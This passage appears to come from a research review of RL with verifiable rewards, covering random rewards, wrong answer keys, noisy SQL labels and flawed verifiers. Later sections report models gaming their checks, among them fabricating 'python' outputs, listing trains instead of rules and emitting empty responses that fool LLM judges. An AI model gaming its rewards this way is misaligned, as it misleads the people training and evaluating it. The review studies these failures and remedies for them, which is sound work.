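Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that already do well on the training problems. Their main example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model finetuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With random rewards and no clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't show similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions.

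The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen models. But this example doesn't rule out contamination, since Chen and colleagues describe both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama as contaminated on MATH-500. The starting score may again be too low, because the 8,192-token limit on responses may have cut off some long chains of thought. Learning to write shorter ones could then have raised the score by itself.

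Their theory doesn't explain the gains either. In a group of $G$ rollouts of which $c$ are right, correct rewards would give the right ones a combined advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

$$c\left(1-\frac{c}{G}\right)$$

Random rewards reduce this to zero on average, and Chen and colleagues call the loss "damage". With 16 rollouts, the damage is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are right. A strong model therefore loses less than one that is right half the time, but so does a weak model, and the strong model still gains nothing on average. Chen and colleagues add that a strong model loses less through wrong answers that earn a reward. This may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

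### Gains on newly generated problems

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the contamination and strength explanations on two saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using newly generated grade-school problems that the model could not have memorised. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from soon afterwards, when the developers had begun training on more selective, task-focused data. They had each checkpoint generate a fixed set of rollouts, then trained both checkpoints on both sets with identical random rewards, 16 times each.

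| Rollouts written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

Contamination can't explain gains on new problems, and a starting score of 13.5 percent isn't strong. The later checkpoint also gained more from the same rollouts and rewards, so the difference must come from the model itself. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use.

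The best scores exaggerate the effect, because picking the best of 16 runs uses the correct answers, which the random reward did not. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The 13.7-point average in the last row is more convincing, since no single run can account for it.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. The prompts contained no mathematics, so training more likely taught the model to respond to the instruction with step-by-step reasoning and a readable answer.

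Shao and colleagues found that random rewards barely changed OLMo2-7B's scores, but they tested it on competition problems, which are much harder for it. *Mirage or Method?* similarly links such effects to how often the base model can already solve the task within several attempts. Random rewards therefore seem to help when a model has an ability that its prompt or usual way of answering keeps it from using. On MATH-500, memorised answers probably add to the gain, but nobody has measured by how much.

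### Controls for a claim that RL worked

A higher score after RL on an answer key doesn't by itself show that the answers mattered. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as controls. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than random rewards and 15.3 more than the format reward. Either difference is a better estimate of what the answer key added than the full gain. Because random rewards give such erratic results, that control needs to be run with several seeds and averaged over all of them.

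Trying several prompts on the untrained model is a much cheaper control. Compared with the placeholder prompt, correct rewards gained only about 10 points.

Researchers also need to test more than one model family. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. A second family is most informative when it improves with correct rewards but not with random ones, as OLMo2-7B did in Shao and colleagues' experiment. A model that improves with neither may be too weak for the task.

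Benchmarks should be newer than the model. Zhu and Kang use AIME 2025 and AMC 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but more recent models need later tests. Small competitions also give imprecise results, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Researchers can generate as many problems as they need, which also rules out memorised answers, but Mao and colleagues' results show that experiments with generated problems still need a control reward.

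## Training on wrong answer keys

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were supposed to be wrong, its score on MATH-500 rose almost as much as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those keys and found that 8 were right. They removed the right keys they could find and trained the same model again. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, and no better than when any boxed answer earned the reward. These wrong keys were answers the model tended to give. A wrong key that the model never produces does much less damage, because no rollout matches it and earns a reward.

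### Checking the labels again

The labels were answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to DeepScaleR questions, counted as wrong because they didn't match the stored answers. Some were right, either because the question had several valid answers and only one was stored, or because the software failed to recognise an equivalent form.

To remove wrong labels, Zhu and Kang gave GPT-5 Pro each question with its label and asked for all the correct answers. Math-Verify then compared the label with this list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that Math-Verify had not matched. Zhu and Kang read 100 of the results, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions, and repeated the process on a new sample. They found no errors in the final 100, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The procedure removed 16.4 percent of the labels and left 12,769 problems.

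If GPT-5 Pro lists a wrong answer as correct, the only effect is a smaller dataset. But if it misses a valid answer, a right label may stay in, and the manual check would not catch this because it measured only the judge's errors. If only 16.4 percent of the original labels were right, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more right ones about 1 percent of the time. So either the first sample was unusual or some right labels remain.

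### Correct keys, wrong keys, random integers and format

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with 16 rollouts per question and no KL penalty. One run used correct keys, another used the wrong ones, and a third used a random integer from 1 to 1,000 as the key for each question. A fourth rewarded any response with a boxed answer.

The model trained on wrong keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than the model trained on correct keys. It also scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than the model trained on the format reward. Training on random integers lowered the model's starting score by 6.7 to 27.8 points, even though Zhu and Kang stopped that run after two passes through the data instead of three. The AIME result is based on only 60 problems, but the loss on MATH-500 is too large to be chance.

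The model trained on wrong keys still did better than the untrained model when each gave one response per problem, but did worse, by up to 6.1 points of pass@k, when each gave several. Training on wrong keys therefore made the model somewhat more reliable on a narrower range of problems. Training on correct keys gave a higher pass@k than every alternative, by 4.6 to 16.6 points.

The reward during training did not show this. It was on average 149 percent higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. Test accuracy with wrong keys peaked at around step 200 and then fell, whereas with correct keys it rose until about step 600. Responses also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME after training on wrong keys and 1,343 after training on correct ones.

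Zhu and Kang also mixed wrong and correct keys. The average drop in score over five benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100 percent. They conclude that no level of noise is safe, although a drop of 1.5 points could be due to chance on benchmarks this small.

These results also suggest that the right labels hidden among the wrong ones explain only part of Shao and colleagues' finding. Their model trained on wrong labels scored only 5.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct labels. If the loss is proportional to the share of wrong keys, making 16.4 percent of them right would reduce the 9.0-point loss in Zhu and Kang's experiment to about 7.5 points. Chance, different training settings or right labels that the check missed could account for the remaining 2.5-point difference.

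### When the model already makes the same mistake

The biscuit problem shows why some wrong keys do more harm than others. Two of its eight rollouts multiply and correctly get 1/2, while three divide and get 9/8. The table shows the advantages GRPO assigns to the rollouts when different answers are stored as the key.

| Stored answer | Rollouts that earn the reward | Their advantage | Advantage of the two right rollouts |
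|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| 9/8 | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 17/12 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 21 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the stored answer is 9/8, training makes the model more likely to divide and less likely to multiply, and this may carry over to other recipe problems. If the stored answer is 21, perhaps because of a typing error, no rollout matches it, so the question only wastes computation.

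Youden's J describes the same difference. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 1 and

$$J = 1 - f_+ - 1 = -f_+$$

where $f_+$ is the share of wrong responses that match the key. J is therefore zero if no response matches and negative otherwise. When the stored answer is 9/8, half of the six wrong rollouts match it and J is −0.5.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key active if the policy can produce it, meaning its probability is above zero, and inactive otherwise. But a language model gives almost any text some probability, so in practice the difference is a matter of degree. A wrong answer that the model gives one time in twenty has a 34 percent chance of appearing at least once in eight rollouts, compared with 0.08 percent for one it gives one time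 in ten thousand.

To compare the two kinds, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions and replaced some of the keys. For inactive keys, they used text that the model was very unlikely to write. For active keys, they used wrong answers from the model's current rollouts, so that some rollout always matched. This is harsher than using a fixed wrong key, which has no effect when the model doesn't produce it. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7 on the other three.

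| Wrong keys | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

With 90 percent inactive keys, only 80 questions had a usable answer, but the model still gained 11.4 points in mathematics. With 90 percent active keys, it ended below its starting score. The results in between are less clear. Going from 10 to 30 percent inactive keys reduced the gain by 5.8 points, while going from 30 to 90 percent reduced it by only 2.5 more, so individual runs probably vary by several points. At 50 percent, this model's mathematics scores with active and inactive keys differ by only 0.6 points, but the difference is about 6 points for both Qwen3-8B-Base and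 a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Even with half the keys wrong and active, all three models improved in mathematics. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the same parameters serve every question, so learning to solve the correctly keyed questions also makes right answers more likely on the others. In their theory this effect wins early in training as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

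$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on questions with correct and wrong keys, and $\gamma$ measures how much training on one question helps on another. If $G_c = G_n$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, training tolerates wrong keys on up to a third of the questions.

The theory assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong key. Zhu and Kang's dataset violates this assumption because its wrong keys were the model's most common answers. It is therefore close to a worst case. A dataset whose errors are mostly typing or scanning mistakes should do less harm.

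### Random keys and random rewards

Training on random integers as answer keys lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores, although training on random rewards had raised them. Random rewards favour right and wrong responses equally, whereas a random key is fixed for each question and almost never correct. It can therefore push the policy away from right answers but almost never towards them. Most groups contain no rollout that matches the key and so have no effect. When one rollout in a group of 16 does match, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and the other 15, including any right ones, get −0.26.

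This explains the direction of the change but not its size, since most random integer keys should be inactive. One possible reason is that an integer answer can match such a key by chance but a fraction or a formula can't, so the policy may learn to answer every question with an integer. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, so even rare matches can change the policy considerably, and Zhu and Kang used no KL penalty to limit the change. Yang and colleagues used a small penalty, their inactive keys were text rather than plausible numbers, and at least a tenth of their keys were always correct.

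### Changes to the algorithm

Zhu and Kang tested whether five variants of GRPO could compensate for half the answer keys being wrong. The variants were Dr. GRPO; DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit; TIS, which corrects for differences between the software used for rollouts and for training; SAPO, which replaces clipping with a smoother limit; and Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which was given the true share of wrong keys.

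None of them beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and none raised pass@k. All scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys.

The forward correction is designed for random errors, but here the verifier rejects every right response on half the questions and, ideally, none on the other half. If the stored answer is 9/8, reweighting the rewards still favours the rollouts that divide, because the rewards for that question don't show that its key is wrong. The experiment is a weaker test of the clipping methods, because Zhu and Kang's settings list one update per batch, which leaves little for clipping to change.

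Zhu and Kang argue that their results invalidate earlier claims that RL tolerates noise. Gupta and Joshi conclude instead that the two sets of experiments involve different kinds of error, since random flips don't follow the model's own mistakes. The mathematics experiments also use only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had memorised many MATH-500 problems and responds unusually well to uninformative rewards. Zhu and Kang's second experiment uses five other models and errors made by people.

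### Human errors in database queries

BIRD is a collection of questions about databases, each with a reference SQL query. A response earns the reward if its query returns the same result as the reference query. A wrong reference query therefore produces a wrong reference answer.

*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) gives an example from a later and larger check of the same dataset. One task was to count the male users who had posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The reference query counted tweets instead of users and set the threshold at more than 10 likes.

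In the earlier study, Zhu and Kang picked 600 BIRD training tasks at random. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked them, and a third helped with the two disagreements. They corrected 372 tasks, or 62 percent. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original or the corrected tasks, and tested them on 498 other BIRD tasks that the company Arcwise had corrected. Models trained on the original tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction, using the 62 percent error rate, did not reliably help. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B did much worse with it than with plain GRPO.

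Zhu and Choi checked 2,500 tasks and found at least one error in 61.1 percent of them. The reference query was wrong in 52.1 percent, the question in 26.2 percent and the background information in 18.2 percent. When they trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, on BIRD's full original training set, its scores fell by 7.0 and 5.0 points on two corrected versions of the test. Training with the same reward on the corrected tasks, about a quarter as many, gave scores 17.1 and 13.9 points higher than training on the original set.

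The errors that people make are often active, because they recur and a model can easily make them too. BIRD's annotators often forgot the SQL keyword DISTINCT, which prevents a query from counting the same user twice. A model trained on the uncorrected data used DISTINCT properly in only 5 of 30 problems that needed it. Errors that repeat across many tasks teach the model a habit, whereas isolated errors affect only the questions where they occur.

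Part of the gain from corrected tasks may come from clearer questions, since Zhu and Choi repaired those too. Models may also learn conventions that the corrected BIRD training and test sets share, such as how to treat ties. But those conventions can't easily explain why training on the corrected tasks also raised Qwen3-235B's scores by 11.8 and 14.0 points on two versions of Spider2, a separate collection of database questions.

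### Error rates in other datasets

Benchmarks have similar problems. Zhu and Choi report that a check of BIRD's development set found errors in 52 percent of tasks. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected 100 of these tasks in four ways and tested 16 systems on them. One system, CHESS, ranked seventh on the original tasks and first on all four corrected versions.

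Mathematics keys seem to be better, but few have had a comparable check. DeepScaleR has about 40,000 problems, and its developers used a Gemini model to extract the answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). GPT-5 Pro judged the stored answer incomplete for 9.0 percent of the problems in Shao and colleagues' wrong-label set. If it was right, at least 3 percent of DeepScaleR's answers, about 1,400, are incomplete. So even the "correct" keys in these experiments are probably imperfect.

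*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports considerable noise from scanning and parsing web pages in NuminaMath, a collection of 860,000 problems, but gives no error rate. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, which mark individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong.

### Repairing the key

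In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong references. Developers often use a stronger model for this. *AceReason-Nemotron* had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and kept the problem only if the most common answer matched the key. This check removes many wrong keys but also discards problems with correct keys that are too hard for DeepSeek-R1. After further filtering for length and difficulty, about 49,000 problems remained. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead recomputed NuminaMath's answers with a Qwen model that could run code, used a reward model to select solutions, and had people check 100 of the results.

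Automatic checks can miss most of the errors in harder material. Zhu and Choi's automatic reviewer, which was based on OpenAI's o3 and could query the database, found only 24.5 percent of the errors, although 90.6 percent of the errors it reported were real. The experts also made mistakes, and 16.2 percent of their first corrections failed a second expert's check. Some tasks needed four rounds.

Wrong queries can still be rewarded when the answer key is correct. In a pilot run with Kimi-K2.6, Zhu and Choi used a program to test whether rewarded queries were equivalent to the reference queries. On average, 32.8 percent of the rewarded queries returned the right result on the training database but would have returned a different result from the reference query on other data.

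Yang and colleagues propose correcting keys during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement, replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent and was also the most common in earlier rounds. With half the keys wrong, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9 when the wrong keys were active and from 36.1 to 44.9 when they were inactive.

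These gains depend heavily on how fast the answer's frequency must rise before it replaces the key. With five other thresholds, the scores were only 35.4 to 37.4 for active keys and 37.7 to 40.2 for inactive ones, so the best results may be partly due to chance. On a larger set of 4,000 questions, the method still gained 3.6 and 5.6 points. The method also works only if the model's most common answer becomes right during training. In Zhu and Kang's dataset, that answer was usually the wrong key, so the method would have corrected few keys.

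## Errors that a model learns to exploit

A flaw in the verifier can reward the same bad behavior on every question, whereas a wrong answer key misleads a model on only one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such flaws in an otherwise perfect arithmetic verifier. When the verifier accepted every response containing the word "python", Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after training with the perfect verifier. Other planted errors only slowed learning or stopped it early. The outcome depended mainly on how often the model already triggered the error and whether the responses that triggered it tended to be right. Real verifiers have similar flaws, but models don't exploit all of them.

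### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited problems like these and check the answers exactly, so the researchers always knew which rewards were wrong. They trained with DAPO for 500 steps, using four rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models solved about a fifth of the problems at the start and about nine tenths after training with a perfect verifier.

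Two of the planted errors were false negatives, in which the verifier rejected right answers if the response contained a common formula marker or was in English. In the false positives, the verifier accepted either answers within a set distance of the right one or any response containing a chosen word. Egashira and colleagues also flipped verdicts at random for comparison. The table shows results on 500 new problems.

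| Verifier used in training | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@16 | OLMo, pass@1 | OLMo, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Rejects the formula marker | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
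| Accepts answers within 10 percent | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

The false negatives delayed learning, but once the models stopped using the formula marker, they improved almost as much as with the perfect verifier. Even rejecting all English responses, which at first included nearly every right answer, caused only a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Random errors also mostly caused delays, but when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training.

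Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses or the word "Certainly". With near misses, it accepted almost every response by about step 50, so all four rollouts in a group earned the same reward and learning stopped. The models had improved by then, but less than the table suggests. Untrained Qwen already scored 53.3 percent when sampled at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens. With near misses, OLMo's pass@16 fell below its starting value.

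Accepting "python" caused a collapse. The models wrote programs they couldn't run and made up the output, whereas with "Certainly" they only opened with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. For the sum above, which comes to 79.637, one "python" response printed −33.054 and still earned the full reward.

These patterns held across three random seeds and two other RL algorithms, and in a shorter run of OLMo3-32B. But the task was easy, and each error had a simple trigger chosen in advance, whereas a real verifier may have several interacting flaws.

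### Initial frequency and conditional advantage

To explain why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the responses containing a trigger $t$ were before training. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage rollout $i$ would get under a perfect verifier. In the biscuit problem, correct rollouts have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. A word that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.58, and a word that appears only in wrong rollouts has −0.58.

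Egashira and colleagues then trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted a different three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the untrained model's responses. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
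| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to accompany right answers led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because learning to answer correctly also made them more frequent. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common, but disappeared and did no harm if they were rare.

A phrase can disappear even if the verifier always rewards it, because the verifier can reward it only in groups where it appears. With four independent rollouts per group, a phrase with a frequency of 5.9 percent appears in 22 percent of groups, and one with a frequency of 12.8 percent appears in 42 percent. In the other groups, the model learns only from right and wrong answers, which makes habits that go with wrong answers less likely. The outcome depends on whether the reward reinforces the phrase faster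 than training on the other groups suppresses it.

Frequency may not be the whole explanation for the last two rows. The prompt included the instruction to "reason step by step", and the collapsed model repeated the prompt repeatedly, which is easier to learn than working "let me verify" into a solution. The experiment had only one run per phrase, so it can't separate the two explanations.

### Why a low initial error rate doesn't protect

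The share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts before training can poorly predict how much its errors harm the trained model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only those above the right answer, or only those below it. The verifier then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trained models were less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because a model learns to consistently overestimate or underestimate when the accepted errors are all on one side.

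The effect of an error can also depend on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so accepting the word did no harm. But accepting near misses made its accuracy collapse at nearly every tolerance tested. Some errors are also hard for a model to trigger. Accepting responses of a certain length, for example, only delayed most runs.

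A verifier error is much less harmful when it occurs only some of the time. With a verifier that accepted "python" responses 80 percent of the time, training was slow but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about step 100. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with the perfect verifier.

A simple calculation helps to explain this. If responses with the trigger are nearly always wrong and the error fires with probability $f$, they earn $f$ on average. Ordinary responses earn the model's accuracy, $p$. The trigger pays better only while

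$$f > p$$

When the error always occurs, using the trigger earns at least as much reward as an honest attempt. When it occurs 80 percent of the time, an honest attempt earns more on average once the model gets more than 80 percent of problems right, which both models can learn to do. At 50 percent, the trigger still earns more at first because the models start at about 20 percent accuracy, but they evidently learned arithmetic before they learned to rely on the trigger.

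### Lists of labels in place of rules

A natural case comes from a benchmark of logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and states which trains go east. The model must write a rule that explains this, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many rules can be valid, so the verifier runs the response as a program and checks that it labels every train correctly, rather than comparing it with a stored rule.

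Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models list the eastbound trains instead of giving a rule that identifies them. The list still passes the check, much as a model could choose the right letter in ReFT's multiple-choice questions despite wrong arithmetic. In some responses, the list was written as a rule that named particular cars. Helff and colleagues detected both kinds by renaming all the trains and cars and running each response again, since only a real rule still works after the renaming.

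| Model | Real rules on the 250 hardest puzzles | Lists on all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Lists were most common on hard puzzles, and GPT-5 nano gave one on 184 of the hardest 250. GPT-5 mini gave more lists when it reasoned for longer. Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to RLVR, since none of the models they classed as trained without it produced any. But two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also produced none, and OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the GPT models. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR than OLMo-3, did produce some.

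Helff and colleagues found more direct evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the objects before checking the answer. In the run with the ordinary verifier, the ordinary reward and the reward after renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the reward after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but such a large and growing gap is unlikely to be chance.

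### Judges exploited during training

Language models used as judges can accept responses that contain no solution. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to exploit their finetuned judge, but not the less accurate off-the-shelf version. Math-Verify checked each response first, but this gave no protection because the judge could overrule any rejection.

Huang and colleagues tracked this by having GPT-4o regrade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's grades agreed with the training reward until about iteration 450. Then the training reward jumped, GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and training collapsed. Most of the responses that the training judge wrongly accepted were meaningless or almost empty.

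Gupta and Joshi describe two similar cases. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94 percent of a policy's responses became the same short phrase, which contained no solution. Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses within about 170 steps.

A judge may have many such flaws, and a policy may never find most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one a policy would exploit first from the number of rewards it would earn per training step at the start:

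$$E = N\,\hat p\,f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is the share of responses that show a particular pattern, and $f$ is the share of responses with that pattern that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 60 percent of the time receives about three rewards per step.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with seven judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy exploited a flaw in the judge. The pattern with the highest $E$ spread first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. This also helps to explain Huang and colleagues' result. On hard problems, Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited the same finetuned judge in all three runs and the off-the-shelf version in one of three. The off-the-shelf judge could also be exploited, but its flaws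 earned fewer rewards at the start.

The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. On these problems, a response that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one in its group to receive a reward, so GRPO gives it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A harder training set can therefore make a flawed judge more harmful.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model showed any of the 14 known patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first taught the model these patterns by supervised finetuning. Runs without this finetuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments show which flaw a policy will exploit first if it already produces the patterns fairly often, but not how it comes to produce them. The experiments also used only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters.

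### Leaky tests that did little harm

Wrong answers that the reward accepts don't always become more common during training. Zhang studied MBPP, which has about three tests per exercise, so some wrong programs pass. A later extension, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps, using the original tests in five runs and only the extra tests in five others.

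The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but held-out accuracy was only 0.20 points lower than with the extra tests. The 90 percent interval for this difference runs from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Results were similar for two other model families.

The models didn't learn to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed near 15 percent throughout training, and doubling the number of training steps didn't increase it. For most of the exercises with many such programs, the models had made the same mistakes before training. Zhang concludes that the tests reward errors the models already made, rather than leading them to learn new ones.

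The original tests also rewarded fewer wrong programs than the extra tests suggested. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, and only 48 percent were really wrong. Many of the rest were correct enough but failed because the extra tests were faulty or used invalid inputs. The damage could also be limited to certain exercises. On 47 held-out exercises with leaky tests, training on the original tests lowered the score by 1.6 points, but five exercises accounted for most of this drop, and the other model families didn't clearly show the same loss.

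A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise usually fails the tests for others, whereas "python" earned a reward on every problem. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, but they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

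Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8 percent of the accepted responses. After training, this share fell to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0 percent over ten runs, although it ended below 12.8 percent in five of them. With three times the learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

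The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes it more likely everywhere, and each problem that rejects it makes it less likely. In a simplified case, the net push has the sign of

$$u - \bar V$$

where $u$ is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and $\bar V$ is the share of all responses that the verifier currently accepts. Training might at first reinforce a wrong answer accepted on 30 percent of problems, then suppress it once the verifier accepts more than 30 percent of responses. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate parameters, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

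Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis for why studies of verifier errors disagree. It is consistent with Zhang's leaky tests and Egashira and colleagues' planted words, but a two-layer model with 64 problems is very different from either setting.

### Remedies tested during training

Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with the perfect one every few steps. When they did this every 10 steps, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. For "python", it only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse took a perfect check every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. Once every response contains the trigger, the flawed verifier accepts them all and gives no learning signal, so the model learns only on the steps that use the perfect verifier. Training on only those steps would show whether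 the flawed verifier was still worth using.

Developers can also train a judge to reject the responses that fool it. Li, Wu and Liu did this, according to Gupta and Joshi, and reduced the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42. The method also prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets. But a new search found inputs that still fooled judges trained this way 9 to 31 percent of the time.

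Blocking one flaw at a time seems to work less well. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule rejecting the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later. The type of judge may matter more. xVerify, which writes out no reasoning, almost never accepted the known patterns, and none of the policies in their experiments exploited it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a larger version of xVerify stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's grades throughout training.

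Helff and colleagues' renaming check removed the loophole it targeted, at least for 500 steps, without a trusted verifier or a better judge. It works because a real rule doesn't depend on names. Checks for other tasks would have to test a different property, one that every right answer has and the exploit lacks, and choosing that property requires knowing the exploit.

### What the training record can't reveal

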